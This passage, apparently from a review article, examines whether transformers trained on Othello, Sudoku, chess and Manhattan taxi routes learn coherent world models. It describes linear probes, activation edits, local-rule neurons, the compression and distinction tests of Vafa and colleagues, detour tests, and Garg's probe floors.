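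A more specific test used pairs of patterns that make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. The researchers switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. If the trees describe the neurons correctly, the model's predictions should worsen much more in the first group.

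| Effect on the move's probability | Legal by the targeted pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the gap on the last measure widened to 7.7 per cent against 0.76 per cent. So the neurons do contribute what their trees describe, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. The researchers acknowledge that the network must have other ways of finding the move.

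Some of the missing neurons may follow rules too long for the trees. A pattern that traps three discs involves five squares, and a tree with four questions cannot check them all. Other neurons may not follow such rules. Singh and colleagues describe layers 0 to 4, which build the board, as more distributed. By their account, Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) identified "flip" circuits there that work across the whole board and carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits are explicitly not rule-based, and a tree fitted to one neuron at a time would miss them. The evidence for local rules is therefore strongest for the step from board to moves. For computing the board itself, there is one well-studied rule and some evidence of a more general mechanism.

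The trees take facts about the true position as inputs, but trees that instead used the board as the probes read it from the activations did about equally well. Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33 per cent, no better than chance, compared with 99.4 per cent before the removal. At that layer, at least, the network seems to have only one board that a linear probe can read, so if many independent rules produce it, they all write their results to the same directions in the activations.

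### Eight layers for 60 moves

The main reply to Lin and colleagues is that an efficient algorithm might look like a bag of heuristics in a network of this shape. Eight layers are too few to update the board one move at a time, and finished boards from earlier moves become available too late to help. If the board after move 29 is complete at layer 5, attention can fetch it only for use in layer 6, when the board after move 30 should already be complete. Any information the network takes from earlier moves must therefore be only partly computed, and information that is probably right may be the most useful it can get.

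Similarly, Othello-GPT has separate rules for separate squares because it runs all its checks at once. A short program for finding legal moves would loop over the squares and directions, repeating one small check. In Othello-GPT, a single vector describes the whole board and the neurons in a layer act on it simultaneously, so the network cannot apply one neuron to each square in turn. It needs a separate detector for each place where a pattern might occur, even if a single sentence could describe all the detectors.

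Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer does not always need one layer per step. Their method works with the effects of moves and leaves the states aside until the end. For each move *a*, let *fₐ* be the function that takes any state *q* to the next one, δ(*q*, *a*). Two moves in a row have the combined effect

*f*₂(*f*₁(*q*)) = δ(δ(*q*, *a*₁), *a*₂)

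which is again a function from states to states. A network can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. Sixty moves take six rounds. Applying the result to the starting state gives the current one exactly, with no guessing.

This construction works for every finite automaton, but it needs vectors about as long as the number of states. Othello has far more possible boards than the 512 numbers in each of Othello-GPT's vectors, so the theorem does not show that eight layers are enough to compute the board exactly. A network would have to use something specific to Othello, such as the rule that a move flips discs only along lines through its own square. Some simpler worlds need far fewer layers. For example, two layers are enough to track a piece that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, regardless of the length of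 the line or the number of moves.

Training can find such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with lists of 100 inputs, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs tracked the state with more than 99 per cent accuracy on new lists. But the solutions were fragile. One task was to determine whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, which a transformer can do in a single layer by counting the 1s and looking up whether the total is odd. The trained networks did well when about half the inputs were 1s, as in training, but worse as the proportion moved away from half, probably because they had seldom or never had to classify the resulting counts. They also failed on longer lists. A recurrent network, which updates its state at every step, had neither problem.

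Liu and colleagues distinguish computational shortcuts, which reach the right answer in fewer steps, from statistical shortcuts, which exploit patterns that happen to hold in the training data. The Othello debate often blurs this distinction. Counting is a sound way to decide between odd and even, but a network that has learned to classify only the common counts can still make errors on unusual lists. Such errors are therefore compatible with both a bag of heuristics and a partly learned algorithm.

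Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined networks' activations to find out which method they had learned for tracking the order of three or five objects. The model receives a list of reshufflings and must give the order after each one. The researchers predicted what traces different methods would leave. For example, a model that simulated the shuffles one by one would compute the state after *n* shuffles only at layer *n*. They compared these predictions with what probes could read at each layer and with the effects of replacing activations from one list with those from another.

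The models trained to track shuffled objects showed no sign of simulating the shuffles step by step. Some combined neighbouring shuffles into ever larger groups, much as in the construction of Liu and colleagues. Others began with a heuristic based on the fact that any shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. They worked out whether the total was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders and leaves 60 of 120 for five objects. These models then used a grouping method to choose among the rest.

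Changing only the order of the training data could lead models with the same design to learn different methods. Those that only grouped shuffles tended to be more accurate on long lists. In those that began with the heuristic, the odd-or-even part stayed accurate on longer lists than the full answer did. Li, Guo and Andreas could also push models towards the heuristic by first training them to identify odd and even shuffles. They caution that the traces are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a method. Shuffling is also simpler than Othello, where the effect of a move depends on the colours already on the board. Still, the experiment shows that one computation can combine a heuristic with a systematic method, so finding heuristics in Othello-GPT does not show that it uses only heuristics.

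### Rules that read a structured state

Sudoku gives a clearer view of how local rules can work together with an internal state. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. The network has to work out which digits are still possible. Unlike Othello-GPT, it does not have to work out hidden colours, because each step names both a cell and its digit.

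Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or three-by-three box were perfect in the middle layers. With 27 such groups and nine digits, there are 243 of these facts, and they are exactly the ones that the rules of Sudoku refer to. To test whether the network uses them, the researchers edited its activations to indicate that a digit it was about to place was already in the target cell's row, column and box. The network changed its prediction in about 99 per cent of cases.

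Rule-like parts of the network write and read this state. Some attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already there. When Kniazev and Fijalkow disabled three of these heads, illegal placements became more likely in the heads' own areas and slightly less likely in other comparable areas. In the last layer, 91 neurons each detect when one particular cell has only one possible digit left, and each of the 81 cells has at least one such neuron.

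When the neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. Earlier layers have already ranked the right digit highest for that cell in 98.8 per cent of cases, so the neuron doesn't have to select it. On boards with two such cells, switching off the neuron for the cell that the network was about to fill lowered the probability of that placement by 0.59 on average and hardly changed the score of the other placement.

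These 91 neurons and the 243 facts together form a systematic procedure, though someone who examined only the neurons might describe them as a bag of rules, one for each cell. The study covers only one network and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that neurons tied to particular cells are not evidence that a network lacks a coherent state.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether different rules can share one internal board. They trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant, such as one in which a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. The same list of moves can then lead to two different boards. But probe directions trained on one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as directions trained on that game. In another experiment, the variant was ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled. The two sets of probe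 directions looked unrelated before rotation, but after it their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

If the board representation were only a by-product of rules about particular tokens, it would probably not keep the same form when the tokens or the flipping rules changed. The result does not show how the network computes either board, so the network could still compute both with many local rules.

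### Do rules exclude a world model?

Whether local rules count against a world model depends on what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the weakest definition, which requires only a decodable state, and a network can meet it by applying local rules. Local rules are also compatible with the claim that the network uses its board representation, since editing that representation changes the network's predictions regardless of how it was computed. Lin and colleagues' findings count against the stronger claim that the network applies one compact transition rule to every square.

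In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Melanie Mitchell argues that a world model must be not only causal but also abstract and easy to use for answering questions. She was sceptical of the original probes, and she and her collaborators tried to refute Nanda's results but failed. She accepts that the internal board affects the predictions. But she argues that if Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT resembles Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well through many special adjustments. Such a model could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board, as a person who understood the game could.

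This is a fair objection to the claim that Othello-GPT understands Othello in general, but a weaker one to the claim that the network tracks the board it was trained on. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares. An ordinary program with tables for 64 squares would also fail on the larger board, even if it followed every normal game perfectly.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) goes further and says that today's generative models learn bags of heuristics "instead of world models". It compares researchers to the blind men in the parable who each touch one part of an elephant. Researchers look for the whole elephant, such as a coherent Othello board, and find "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there".

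This is too strong a description of Othello-GPT, given the probe and edit results, which Lin and colleagues accept. The comparison better fits the rules that produce the board, since some of them contradict one another.

Studies of language models add to the confusion by defining "heuristic" in different ways. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that an earlier study of arithmetic identified heuristics from the activity of neurons, while its own definition is based on the structure of the task and assumes nothing about the mechanism. A neuron can be local and still exact, like the detectors for legal moves in Othello, and a model can behave as if it followed a rule of thumb without having a neuron for it.

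The magazine's best argument is that a model with only a patchwork of local rules is less robust. Rules that correct one another's mistakes in ordinary games may stop doing so in unusual ones, and the model then has no other method to use. Lin and colleagues did not test this in Othello-GPT. The magazine's example is the taxi networks, which give nearly perfect directions through Manhattan until a few streets are blocked.

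## The case that accurate predictions hide an incoherent world

Vafa and colleagues compare the whole sequences that a network accepts with those that the world allows, without examining its activations. They argue that a network can choose a legal next move almost every time while carrying no information about the state, so a near-perfect score on the legal-move test is weak evidence of a world model. By their tests, the taxi networks have an incoherent model of Manhattan, but Othello-GPT passes.

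### What it takes to recover a world

In a deterministic finite automaton, the current state and the next move determine the next state. Vafa and colleagues include a "reject" state with no way out. Every illegal move leads there, so a list of moves is legal if it never reaches that state.

Let *L*ᵂ(*q*) be the set of all continuations that the world *W* allows from state *q*, and let *L*ᵐ(*s*) be the set that model *m* accepts after a list *s*. The model recovers the world if

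*L*ᵐ(*s*) = *L*ᵂ(*q*)

for every state *q* and every list *s* that leads to it.

The researchers prove that a model meets this condition exactly when, after every legal list, it accepts all the legal next moves and no others. This is because a list is legal if each of its moves is legal when it is made. Checking next moves would therefore be enough for a model that never made a mistake, but a model can be nearly perfect on next moves and still be far from recovering the world.

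Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Now take a model that gives every column a probability of one in seven, regardless of the moves so far. It has no information about the board. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, it can hold any number from 0 to 1,000, and the share of states in which no column is full is

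(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

So in over 99 per cent of states, every column is a legal move. On a board with the usual six rows, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent.

The example shows that the legal-move test can mislead, but it doesn't explain the taxi networks' scores. A typical Manhattan intersection has legal turns in only two of the eight compass directions, so random guesses would usually be wrong.

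### Where two states differ

Vafa and colleagues based a better test on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, published in the late 1950s. Two lists are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In an automaton with no redundant states, each state corresponds to one group of equivalent lists. If two lists lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. That continuation may be many moves long, so a test of single moves can miss it.

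The researchers call the continuations that are legal from both states the *interior* of the pair. The *boundary* consists of the continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂ and that stay in the interior until their last move. For the Othello openings D3 and C4, for example, the sequence C3, B3 is on the boundary, because C3 is legal after both openings but B3 is then legal only if the game opened with D3.

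For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that are legal on both boards, although the shortest sequence on the boundary has four moves.

A model has boundaries too. Take two lists *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to the states *q*₁ and *q*₂. Let *B*ᵂ be the true boundary between the states, and let *B*ᵐ be the set of minimal continuations that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Two measures compare them:

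boundary recall = |*B*ᵂ ∩ (*L*ᵐ(*s*₁) ∖ *L*ᵐ(*s*₂))| / |*B*ᵂ|

boundary precision = |*B*ᵐ ∩ (*L*ᵂ(*q*₁) ∖ *L*ᵂ(*q*₂))| / |*B*ᵐ|

The bars count the members of a set, ∩ keeps what two sets share, and ∖ removes everything in the second set from the first. Recall is the share of real differences that also appear in the model's behaviour. Precision is the share of differences in the model's behaviour that are real. The Connect-4 guesser has a recall of 0 for every pair of states, because it accepts the same moves after every list.

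The *sequence distinction* test applies both measures to lists that lead to different states. The *sequence compression* test applies precision to lists that lead to the same state. Two such lists have no real boundary between them, so any difference in what the model accepts is an error. A pair scores 1 if there is no difference and 0 otherwise.

### A worked example on six intersections

An invented map can illustrate both tests. Six intersections lie in two rows, with P, R and T above U, V and X. One-way streets run east along each row and south from each upper intersection to the one below it. Every ride starts at P and ends at X.

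| Turns so far | Current intersection | Legal next turns | Turns the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | P | E, S | E, S |
| E | R | E, S | E, S |
| S | U | E | E |
| E, E | T | S | S |
| E, S | V | E | E |
| S, E | V | E | E, S |

The network makes one mistake. After the moves S, E, it accepts a turn south, where there is no street, and then the end token, as if the taxi had arrived at X. If it gives E a higher probability than S at that point, its top prediction is always legal and it scores perfectly on the legal-move test.

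The lists S, E and E, S both lead to V, so the same moves are possible after either. The network accepts S after one list but not the other, so the pair scores 0 for compression.

The distinction test compares R, which the taxi reaches by E, with U, which it reaches by S. From R the taxi can go south immediately, or east and then south. From U its only route is east twice. The true boundary therefore has two members, the single turn S and the sequence E, S. The network accepts S only from R, which is correct, but it accepts E, S from both, so its recall is 1/2. Its precision is 1 because the one difference it draws between R and U is real. If it also accepted a turn west from R but not from U, its boundary would have two members, only one of them real, and its precision would fall to 1/2.

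These calculations treat each turn as either accepted or rejected by the network, but the final step of a transformer gives every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a continuation as accepted only if every token in it has a probability above a threshold ε, which they set at 0.01. Suppose the network on the invented map gives the illegal turn south a probability of 0.02. It fails the compression test at their threshold but passes every test at a threshold of 0.05.

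### Three networks trained on Manhattan

For the taxi experiment, the researchers trained a small and a large transformer on each of the three sets of routes and kept whichever did better on routes held out from training. The "noisy" shortest paths come from 50 versions of the city with different random delays on the streets.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Tokens | Network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
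| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers, 89.3 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |

For origins and destinations that they had not seen paired in training, all three networks produced routes that were legal from start to finish between 96 and 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

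To run the compression test, Vafa and colleagues picked a random state and took two random walks backwards from it, each with the same number of steps, to get two different routes to that state. They then had the network produce 30 complete continuations of one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if even one token fell below the threshold. For the distinction test, they compared 1,000 random pairs of states. They worked out the true boundary from all continuations of up to five turns and estimated the network's boundary from 30 samples.

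The table gives their results alongside those of two older tests, the legal-move test and a linear probe that reads the current intersection from the last layer. The standard errors are 0.02 or less.

| | Legal-move test | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
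| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three networks score almost the same on the older tests but very differently on the new ones. The random-walk network shows why both new tests are needed. It almost always behaves differently after routes to different states, as it should, but half the time it also wrongly behaves differently after two routes to the same state. A network that treated every route as leading to a different state would have the same fault in an extreme form, with perfect recall and no compression.

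Compression scores depend heavily on how many moves ahead the test looks. The random-walk network scored 100 per cent when the researchers looked only at the next turn, but 50 per cent when they looked at complete continuations. This drop is expected from their argument that single-move tests miss the incoherence. The shortest-path network also did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets, though the researchers did not establish why.

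### Redrawing the city from the network's routes

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes imply. They fixed the intersections in their real positions and used an algorithm to fill in the streets. The algorithm follows each route turn by turn, using real streets where they exist. If a route requires a street that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds one from the current intersection to whichever nearby intersection lets it follow the most remaining turns. In the main version, at most four streets can leave an intersection, and none can be longer than half a mile. The algorithm drops any route it can't fit within these limits.

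The researchers had each network produce 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections. These pairs were harder than the ones in training, and the share of legal routes fell from over 95 per cent to between 65 and 80 per cent. In the map from the random-walk network, false streets appear all over Manhattan. Some pass over other streets, and some have impossible directions, such as a street labelled north-west that heads east. Even with these false streets, the algorithm had to drop 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. The maps were still incoherent when the researchers loosened the limits on the streets, and when they chose origins and destinations as in training.

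A few errors might be enough to ruin such a drawing, even if the network had learned the right map. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled one random turn in 20 per cent of them, to match the share of the random-walk network's routes that were illegal. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes.

The control makes it unlikely that the false streets come from isolated slips in writing out a route, but it is less informative about other kinds of error. When a single label is wrong, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so one short false street can usually repair it. If a network had the right map but lost track of the taxi's position, it would keep giving directions for the wrong place, and the repairs would be much more extreme. Beckmann and colleagues argued in 2026 that this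 happens in the random-walk network. The drawings show what Manhattan would have to look like for the routes to be legal, which may differ from any map inside the network.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

The detour test measures whether incoherence matters in practice. The network gives directions for a ride, but at each turn there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its choice with another legal turn. They pick this turn at random in random detours, and pick the legal turn the network considers least likely in adversarial detours. They always leave a way to reach the destination within 100 turns. The table shows the share of rides that were legal throughout.

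| Network | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
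| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Routes in the shortest-path data average just under 40 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides should include at least one. About a third of the shortest-path network's rides failed. One unexpected turn therefore seems usually to have been enough to make the network give an illegal direction later on, whereas a driver with a map would find a new route.

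In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the 1 per cent condition as closing 1 per cent of the streets, and says that accuracy fell to 67 per cent. This description is loose, because the test leaves every street open and changes about one turn in a hundred. The drop occurred only in the two networks trained on shortest paths. Detours at 10 per cent of turns did not affect the random-walk network, which still completed 93 per cent of rides when half its turns were subject to adversarial detours.

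The random-walk network does far better than the other two on the detour, compression and distinction tests. Vafa and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that their tests measure something real. Agreement across only three networks is limited evidence, but the legal-move test did not reveal that the performance of two of them would collapse after a single detour.

### Othello passes

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. For the compression test, they simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games reached. The last two columns show the share of games that stayed legal when 10 per cent of moves were subject to detours.

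| | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Random detours | Adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When half of all moves were detours, the network trained on random games still played at least 97 per cent of games legally, while the network trained on championship games did so in at most 1 per cent.

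These results support the view that Othello-GPT tracks the board, and they come from researchers with no stake in its probes. If Lin and colleagues are right that the model works by many local rules, the results also suggest that a large collection of such rules can behave almost exactly like the real game over long sequences. However, the compression test compared short openings, because two random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves. The continuations ran to the end of the game, but the test provides little evidence about long, different histories that lead to the same crowded board.

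The championship network's scores are harder to interpret. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) points out that a network trained on expert games has no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones, since neither appears in the data. A legal move that no good player would make can therefore fall below the threshold and count as rejected, which lowers recall.

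Compression may suffer too, because a network that predicts human moves well might give different probabilities after two histories that lead to the same board. Only the current board determines which moves are legal, but the earlier moves can show how skilled the players are, and Karvonen found that a chess network uses such information. The detour results don't have this problem, because they require only that the network's top choice be legal. They leave little doubt that the championship network loses track of the board when play becomes unusual.

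The researchers also tested eight large language models of the time on puzzles about the seating of three people, where the state is the set of arrangements that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the whole arrangement. But when it was given two sets of clues with the same meaning and asked which further clues were possible, its answers were consistent in only 21 per cent of cases. The other models scored between 8 and 53 per cent on this consistency test. These scores aren't comparable with those of the taxi networks, because the researchers couldn't see the language models' probabilities and had to ask for verdicts in words, with only five further clues per case.

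### The choice of threshold

Balogh and Jelasity call the probability threshold "ad hoc", and the random-walk network's scores do depend heavily on it. Vafa and colleagues report these scores at four thresholds, using smaller samples than in their main results.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
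| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a lower threshold, the network accepts more continuations after every route, which improves compression but eventually ruins distinction. The researchers conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold because it never does well on all three measures. That is true, but the severity varies a great deal. At a threshold of 0.0001, the network passes the compression test for 79 per cent of states and is nearly perfect on distinction. This is a much milder failure than in the main results, where it passes compression for 50 per cent. The researchers also tried rules that accept the top few tokens, or the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share. The most favourable of these gave a compression score of 0.73 with perfect distinction.

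A fixed threshold also turns small differences in probability into complete disagreements. With a threshold of 0.01, a legal turn that has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another counts as accepted in the first case and rejected in the second.

The two networks trained on shortest paths scored badly on distinction at every threshold, with recall never above 0.34. But a perfect route planner would also score badly. Even with the whole map, it would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the distinction test would count each of those turns as a missed street. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still applies the test to shortest-path networks, with a threshold of 0.01, so its scores are open to the same doubt.

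The case against the shortest-path network is stronger on compression and detours, because the best route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. A perfect planner would therefore pass the compression test and find its way after a detour. Compression is less clear-cut for the noisy network, whose training routes came from 50 versions of the city's traffic. The turns so far can indicate which version applies, so a good predictor would use them and might treat two routes to the same state differently.

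### Worlds with known, finite rules

The tests require a world that researchers can write down as a finite automaton, which Vafa and colleagues name as their main limitation. Othello and Manhattan's street map fit this requirement, but most of what a language model learns about does not. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the ideas behind compression and distinction would carry over to more complex worlds, or to worlds whose rules nobody fully knows, but they did not show how.

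A model that recovers its world accepts every legal sequence and no illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity cite an old theoretical result that no method can be sure of learning this from examples alone, even for finite automata. They propose a weaker standard, *soundness*, which requires only that the model never choose an illegal move. This standard avoids the threshold and works for worlds more complex than finite automata, but a sound model could still give no probability to most legal moves.

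To test soundness, the two researchers had opponents play legal chess moves against 24 networks and try to provoke an illegal reply. None of the networks was sound. One opponent followed the rule used for the adversarial detours, always playing the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 52 per cent of games. An opponent that played at random succeeded in 67 per cent, and one that looked for the move most likely to lead to an illegal reply succeeded in 97 per cent. Adversarial detours are therefore not a worst-case test, and a network that passes them may still have serious faults.

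Vafa and colleagues' standard can still be useful despite the theoretical result, which rules out a guarantee of success for every possible automaton. A network may come close to meeting the standard on a particular automaton. Othello-GPT scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all three measures, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a compression score of 0.71 on taxi routes after a change in the training objective.

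### One mismatch fails the pair

The compression test has no partial credit. To pass, a pair of routes needs the network to accept every token in all 30 continuations. If each continuation has 50 tokens, that makes 1,500 chances to fail. Suppose the network wrongly rejects one token in 2,000 and these errors are independent of one another. The share of pairs that pass is then

(1 − 1/2,000)¹·⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47

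which is close to the random-walk network's score. Real errors probably come in clusters, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a score of 0.50 can come from rare mistakes. It doesn't have to mean that the network confuses half the places in Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues later found that the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 when they kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away.

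The strict rule is reasonable because directions with one impossible turn don't get a taxi to its destination, and the definition of recovery covers sequences of every length. The shortest-path network's low score also depends little on the number of samples, since it was still only 0.14 with 10 continuations instead of 30. The rule matters more for the random-walk network, which makes errors less often. Its score alone can't distinguish a wrong map from an occasional error on a long ride.

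*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses a graded version of compression. For two lists that lead to the same state, it divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after at least one. However, this measures activity inside the network, and two lists can activate mostly the same neurons and still lead to different predictions.

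## Does the decoded state decide the next move?

Both sides of the Othello debate accept that probes can decode the board and that editing the network's representation of it changes the predicted moves. In chess, however, Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the decoded board plays no causal part in predicting the next move in most of their 24 networks. How far these results conflict depends on what a probe's score can show and where in the network the probe is applied.

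### What a probe can read without a world model

The list of moves completely determines the Othello board, so a network can't add information about the board, only make it easier to read. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from the moves alone, without the network's help. The probes used on Othello-GPT probably didn't do this, because the 2022 probes failed on an untrained network and much simpler linear probes later succeeded on the trained one.

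Even a weak probe can mislead if it can score well when the network tracks something simpler than the board state. Suppose a network records only who placed each disc and ignores all flips. After the moves D3, C3, C4, its record is wrong about D4 but right about the other 63 squares. The record would contain more errors later in the game, but a probe could still read much of the true board from it.

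Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much. Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that never simulate a flip, and called their accuracy the "floor". The simplest summary gives the number of moves played and the position of the square, and it led to an accuracy of 0.62. Adding details about the last four moves raised this to 0.66. The richest summary also includes whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how long ago. A probe has to beat this floor to show that the activations contain anything about flips. Garg expresses the result as a share of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, the best possible score:

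*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the ceiling is 1. Garg ran the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 random games and trained linear and non-linear probes on eight positions from each game. The table compares the probes with the richest summary.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | *U*, linear | Non-linear probe | *U*, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
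| mine/yours/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a classifier that doesn't account for flips, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks them. A linear probe using "mine" and "yours" labels closes 92 per cent of the gap.

The 0.45 for the non-linear black/white probe is probably too low. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. The best two-layer probe of 2022 had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, which would close about 91 per cent of the gap between the same floor and perfect accuracy.

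Garg's floor rules out one simple explanation, but not a collection of rules that guess which discs have flipped, like the A4 rule that Lin and colleagues found. Garg notes that a floor based on such guesses would be higher, but did not measure one. The comparison also doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe reads.

Probe scores need to be compared with a baseline outside Othello too. Earlier researchers trained probes to find where named places in New York City are from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models. The probes had an *R*² of 0.22 for a small model and 0.36 for a large one. A classifier given only short strings of letters from the names reached 0.33, so these scores can't show that either model contains a map of the city.

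### Conditions for a world model

The floor is a practical version of the requirement that a world model be "learned", one of several conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set in 2025. The table shows how these conditions apply to Othello-GPT.

| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT, trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A simple function reads the state from the activations | A linear probe is about 99% accurate |
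| Learned | No equally simple function reads it from the input | A linear classifier that knows who placed each disc is 80% accurate |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads it from the output | The openings D3 and C4 give different boards but the same legal replies |
| Causal | The state determines some aspect of the output | Edits to the board change which moves the network predicts |
| Causally complete | The state determines the whole output | Nobody has shown this |

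The "emergent" condition excludes tasks that require the network to output the state directly. If researchers train a network to label the mood of a text, finding the mood in its activations would be unsurprising. Othello-GPT only has to output legal moves, and even a perfect list of them doesn't determine the whole board.

One of the three researchers' examples shows the difference between causal and causally complete. A network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a neuron whose activity followed the reviewer's mood. Holding the neuron at one value made the network write favourable reviews, and holding it at another made it write hostile ones. The neuron controlled the mood of the text but did not by itself determine the next character.

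Causal completeness is probably too strict a requirement for most networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow the conditions to hold approximately, so a network can have a world model and also rely on heuristics. They think Othello-GPT does both. They also allow "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input, and suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones.

Their advice on edits is directly relevant to the chess results. A probe may decode the state from one layer even when an effective edit has to change several, because all the layers share one residual stream.

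### Provoking illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity trained 12-layer transformers with 86 million parameters on six sets of chess games. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

They trained four networks on each set. One learned to predict the next token, as usual. Another learned to give equal probability to every legal continuation. The third and fourth used these same objectives, respectively, plus a term that rewarded accurate decoding of the board by a linear probe on the last layer.

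Each network then played Black from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from its own training games. The opponent chose only legal moves, using one of five methods, and won if the network broke the rules. The table gives the share of games the opponent won against networks trained only to predict the next token.

| The opponent plays the legal move that | 500,000 random games | 2 million random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
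|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes some illegal reply most probable | >99% | >99% | 97% | 39% |
| most increases the probe's error | 89% | 78% | 54% | 6% |
| the network thinks least likely (adversarial detours) | 95% | 84% | 52% | 7% |
| comes up at random | 95% | 85% | 67% | 11% |
| the network thinks most likely | 42% | 41% | 17% | 29% |

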